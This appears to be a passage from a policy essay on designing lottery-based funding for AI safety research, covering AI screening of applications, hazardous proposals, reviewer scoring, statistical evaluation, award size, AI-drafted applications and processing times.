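Even judging proposals on feasibility can favor topics that are already well studied. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imaginary projects on AI-driven news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data, measures and early results. The other concerns a language with few speakers, which has no dataset or agreed measure of success. A panel could fairly call the English project more feasible, but if that always decides the competition, the other language "stays poorly studied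 because it was poorly studied before". Work on new definitions of agency has the same disadvantage. A funder could assess whether the first year of such a project is feasible, rather than the whole plan.

To check whether its screening is too strict, the program could send a random 40 of its 600 rejected applications to new readers each round. If they approved eight, the program would probably be rejecting around 120 competent proposals.

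### Screening by machine

A funder with 800 applications to read may want an AI model to screen them. CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, tried this in 2026. Its AI tool rejected half of the proposals in one call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days after that article, the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had promised to review every application again.

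Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's scores, averaged over ten attempts, had a correlation of 0.26 with the average scores of outside reviewers and 0.17 with those of panel members. Its correlation with a single outside reviewer was 0.19, nearly as high as the 0.24 between one outside reviewer and another. The gap was much larger for panel members, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Yusuf suggests that models might pick out the weakest proposals for quick rejection or replace one human reviewer.

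All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well match reviewers more closely. But a model that imitates the average reviewer also imitates the preferences of the largest school of thought, so a closer match would not make it a safe screener for a divided field. UKRI, the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, plans a trial that will compare an AI's conclusions on past applications with the decisions people made. Close agreement with past panels would not show that the AI can identify good research. An AI safety program would also face a conflict of interest if the model's developer sells products that applicants want to test. The program could still use a model to point out possible errors to a human reader, as long as the reader makes the decision.

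### Removing hazardous proposals

Some safety research is dangerous to carry out or publish. A team might train a model to deceive its overseers, or collect prompts that make a model explain how to produce a pathogen. Reviewers can weigh the danger against the value of the work, but a lottery gives every proposal in the pool the same chance. If three hazardous proposals got into the pool of 80, there would be a 58% chance that at least one won.

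The funder has to screen out dangerous projects before the draw. If it instead inspected the winners afterward and cancelled dangerous awards, applicants would have reason to doubt that the draw was binding. Removing hazardous projects from the winners but not from the losers would also bias any later comparison of the two groups.

One informed objection that a proposal is hazardous should be enough to pause it until somebody has investigated the objection. Reviewers could use this rule against rival schools of thought. Some alignment researchers believe that certain kinds of safety work speed up AI development in general, and one of them could call a competitor's entire agenda hazardous. The funder should therefore require objectors to name a specific harm and explain how the project would cause it. Security specialists with no stake in the dispute could then judge the objection, and could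 let applicants fix the problem, for example by leaving some results out of the published paper.

### Reviewers and their scores

If each of the 200 screened proposals gets four reviews, the program needs 800 reviews. Eighty reviewers could write ten each, but a small field may not have 80 qualified people who haven't applied. UKRI is expanding distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. If every screened applicant reviewed four other proposals, that would also produce 800 reviews, and staff could choose reviewers from different schools for each proposal. Applicants might mark down their competitors, but the program could reduce the temptation by splitting the proposals into two groups with separate budgets and having each group's applicants review the other group's proposals.

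Staff should record every reviewer's score and school, not just the average score. Scores of 9, 9, 3 and 3 have the same average as four 6s, but only the first set suggests that a proposal belongs in the lottery. Goldberg and colleagues note that a funder can turn individual scores into an interval by taking the lowest and the highest. It can also calculate each proposal's total under several reasonable weightings of the criteria and use the range of totals.

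The program could use these intervals to check its lottery pool. If one proposal has scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9 and another has 4, 5, 5 and 6, the first proposal's lowest score is above the second's highest, so the two don't belong in the same draw. The panel should reconsider the stronger proposal for a direct award, or the reviewers should leave the weaker one out of the draw.

Individual scores would also let the funder compare its reviewers. After several rounds, it could see whether the projects chosen by lottery that AI control researchers had scored highly did better than those that agent foundations researchers had preferred. With a hundred winners, this comparison would be a rough guide at most.

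### What the draw could measure

Twenty winners and 60 losers give the program a fair comparison of what its grants achieve. Suppose 30% of projects succeed by some yes-or-no measure. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups' success rates is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)(1/w + 1/l)]

where p is the success rate, w the number of winners and l the number of losers. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no result, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Dividing it by the size of each group gives the uncertainty in that group's success rate, and the uncertainties add up because the groups are separate. For one round, the sum is 0.21 × (1/20 + 1/60) = 0.014. Its square root is 0.118, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

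If 45% of winners and 25% of losers succeeded in the first round, the 20-point difference could easily be luck. Five rounds would produce 100 winners and 300 losers and cut the margin of error to about 10 points. The funder should compare winners with losers within each round before combining the results, because the applicants will change each year.

A true effect as large as the margin would be detected only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the grants would have to raise the success rate by about 33 points with one round of data or 15 points with five. Adding more losers hardly helps, because 20 winners would leave a margin of 20 points even with an unlimited number of losers. If a grant raises a project's chance of success by 20 points but half of the losers get equivalent funding elsewhere, the measured difference will be only 10 points.

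Citations are a poor measure of success in a young field like AI safety. Assessors could instead check whether, three years later, another team has reproduced a result, used it in its own work or given up an approach because of it. For a method of catching sabotage by AI models, they could test whether it still works on newer models. For a definition of agency, they could look for someone else's theorem or experiment that depends on it. The assessors should come from more than one school of thought and shouldn't know which applicants won the lottery. They have to judge the losing applicants in the same way, including those who did the work without a grant.

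Large schools have an advantage on this measure too, because they have more people who might use a result. The draw spreads that advantage evenly between winners and losers on average, so the advantage doesn't bias the estimated effect of a grant, though it would bias a comparison between schools.

The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluators surveyed grantees but not the nearly 5,000 rejected applicants. European data-protection law made contacting them harder. A new program can avoid this problem by asking all applicants, when they apply, to agree to a short follow-up.

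To compare its jury with chance, the foundation entered the jury's favourites in a lottery with the other fundable proposals, so that both groups of winners came from the same pool. It drew as many projects as the jury had picked and did not replace any that the jury had already chosen. The program above could likewise add the panel's 30 favourites to the other 80 proposals. A draw of 20 would then include about five of the favourites, and the officers could spend the money for those five on extra awards.

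### Award size

The Alignment Project's grants averaged about £450,000, so 60 of them cost £27 million. For the same money, the program could pay £600,000 for each of 40 projects chosen by people and £150,000 for each of 20 drawn by lottery. It would then award a third of its grants but only a ninth of its money by lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation's grants were similarly small, at no more than €120,000 for up to 18 months. Bendiscioli and colleagues doubt that researchers would accept a similar lottery for large grants.

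Small grants probably have small effects, which may be too small to detect even with five rounds of data, and £150,000 won't keep a team together for long. They make most sense as a first stage. A theorist who wins a draw could spend a year making an idea precise, then use that work to ask the panel for more money. This would help researchers in Trattner and LaRosa's position, who have a good question but can't yet write a competitive application.

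UKRI, by contrast, is moving towards fewer, larger and longer awards for research on government priorities. Britain's science minister has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", and fewer competitions do mean less time spent on applications. But Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that when grants are larger, more depends on each application. In a field with rival schools, larger grants also make backing the wrong school more damaging. A program that replaced its 60 awards with ten large ones might leave several schools without funding.

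### Giving reasons and keeping trust

Public funders often have a legal duty to explain their decisions, as EU institutions do. In a program that uses a lottery, telling applicants that their number was not drawn explains only the last step. They can still ask why the panel didn't fund their proposal directly, or why someone else's entered the draw. The program should publish its rules before the call opens, keep the reviews that determined whether each proposal was funded, entered in the draw or rejected, and tell unsuccessful applicants at which stage they were turned down. For hazardous proposals, staff may have to give a less detailed explanation to avoid revealing dangerous information.

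The draw is easy to document. At the Volkswagen Foundation, staff and jurors took turns at a bingo drum that cost about $50, and a legal officer signed a record of the procedure, which took about an hour. Swiss law allows such draws, but a public program elsewhere would need its own legal advice.

Winners may worry more about their reputation than about the law. In the foundation's survey, 84% of grantees thought the lottery encouraged risky proposals, but 48% feared that it could harm recipients' standing and 56% that it could let in weaker projects. The foundation never told grantees whether they had been chosen by the jury or by lottery. A public funder would find this secrecy hard to justify, since it couldn't explain its decisions. It could tell each applicant privately how their application was decided, publish one list of winners without marking who was chosen by lottery, and release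 anonymous data once enough rounds have passed.

Politicians will also have to defend the program against the charge that it raffles off money for preventing an AI disaster. They can answer that experts approved every proposal in the draw. CRANE's rejections could not be defended in the same way. Swiss fellowship applicants did not object to a small lottery among proposals that a panel had discussed, whereas British academics protested when an AI tool rejected proposals that no human had read. These cases differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but a funder would be wise to have people read every application.

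### Applications drafted with AI

AI models have made applications much easier to write. In July 2025 NIH (2025) announced that it would accept at most six applications from each lead researcher per calendar year, not counting those for training grants and conferences. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH also stopped treating applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, and warned that it could end a grant if it detected such writing after the award.

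Grant applications have risen sharply in Europe, though AI explains only part of the rise. The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, which support early-career researchers. That was 60% more than a year earlier, after increases of 22% and 13% in the two previous calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the council had also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of seven. This change can't explain why applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026. That rise might be due to AI making proposals easier to write, but it might also be due to a shortage of money elsewhere.

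The content of proposals may be changing as well. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied funded and unfunded proposals from two large American universities, along with all public NSF and NIH awards. They estimated AI use from the choice of words in each abstract. When the same researcher used AI more heavily, the proposal was closer to work that the agency had recently funded. Distinctiveness was about five percentile points lower with heavy AI use than with light use among NSF awards, and about four points lower among NIH awards.

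Style alone doesn't explain this, since the distinctiveness of abstracts from 2021 barely changed when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite them. Heavy AI use was also associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher at NIH, but with no clear difference at NSF. The study can't show that AI caused any of this. Researchers may, for instance, rely on AI more when writing up a safe idea in a hurry. Still, a panel that already prefers familiar work may soon receive more of it.

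The number of applications per person matters more in a draw. If a researcher has five proposals in the pool of 80, the chance of winning at least one of the 20 awards rises from 25% to 77%. A limit of six a year would not prevent this, so a program with a draw should accept one application per lead researcher per round. The Swiss and New Zealand funders already have similar limits, and UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme* reports that the ERC has limited how many proposals a researcher may submit under one annual programme.

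Limiting applications per institution would do more harm. UKRI has let universities submit only one application as lead in some competitions, and Salmon warns that this shifts selection to universities, which may have less experience with it and add their own biases. The Alignment Project's 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so a limit of one each would have excluded at least 40% of the applications. A computer science department with one slot would probably submit the backdoor study rather than the definition of agency, so the funder would never see the second proposal.

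An AI safety program would also struggle to enforce a ban on AI-written text. Its applicants work with AI models every day, and an honest researcher may not know where the model's contribution ends. The program would do better to test whether applicants understand what they have submitted. UKRI plans to use interviews for similar checks on higher-risk awards. Interviewing each of the 80 applicants in the pool for half an hour would take 40 hours. The interviewers should only pass or fail applicants, since scoring them would reward charm and fluent English.

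### Time from application to award

The ERC's 2026 Starting Grants call closed on 14 October 2025 with 4,807 applications, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* reports that the ERC named the winners on 3 September 2026, nearly 11 months later, and could fund only 8.8% of the proposals. Such a delay matters more in alignment research than in history. An alignment researcher who had proposed to test a defence on the latest AI models would have started work after developers had replaced those models.

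Smaller programs are faster. The Volkswagen Foundation took three to five months to process between 425 and 824 applications. Britain's Alignment Project took just over five months from its deadline to the announcement. AISI promises to shortlist Challenge Fund applicants within two to four weeks, give them about two weeks to complete the full application, and decide within another four weeks, for a total of ten weeks at most. UKRI wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031.

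The program above could aim to finish in 11 weeks. If two people screened each of the 800 short applications, 40 screeners would read 40 each and could finish in two weeks. Reviewers might need five weeks for the 800 full reviews, and security specialists could check for possible hazards during that time. The panel meeting, interviews and draw would take two more weeks, and contracts would take the last two. Most of the time goes on finding reviewers and waiting for them, and replacing the draw with another panel discussion would add only days, so speed is a weak argument for a lottery.

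Rushing applicants puts newcomers at a disadvantage. People who already work on alignment can write a good proposal in two weeks, while an economist or mathematician new to the field needs longer to find out what others have tried. Announcing fixed deadlines a year ahead would help newcomers more than a long delay after the deadline does.

Some proposals also lose value faster than others. A definition of agency will be as useful next year as it is now, so its author loses little by waiting for a lottery. A study of a fault in a new model may be worthless in six months, so program officers should be able to fund it within weeks. For experiments that lose value more slowly than that but still can't wait indefinitely, the funder can specify the research question in the grant and let the team choose the models when work begins.
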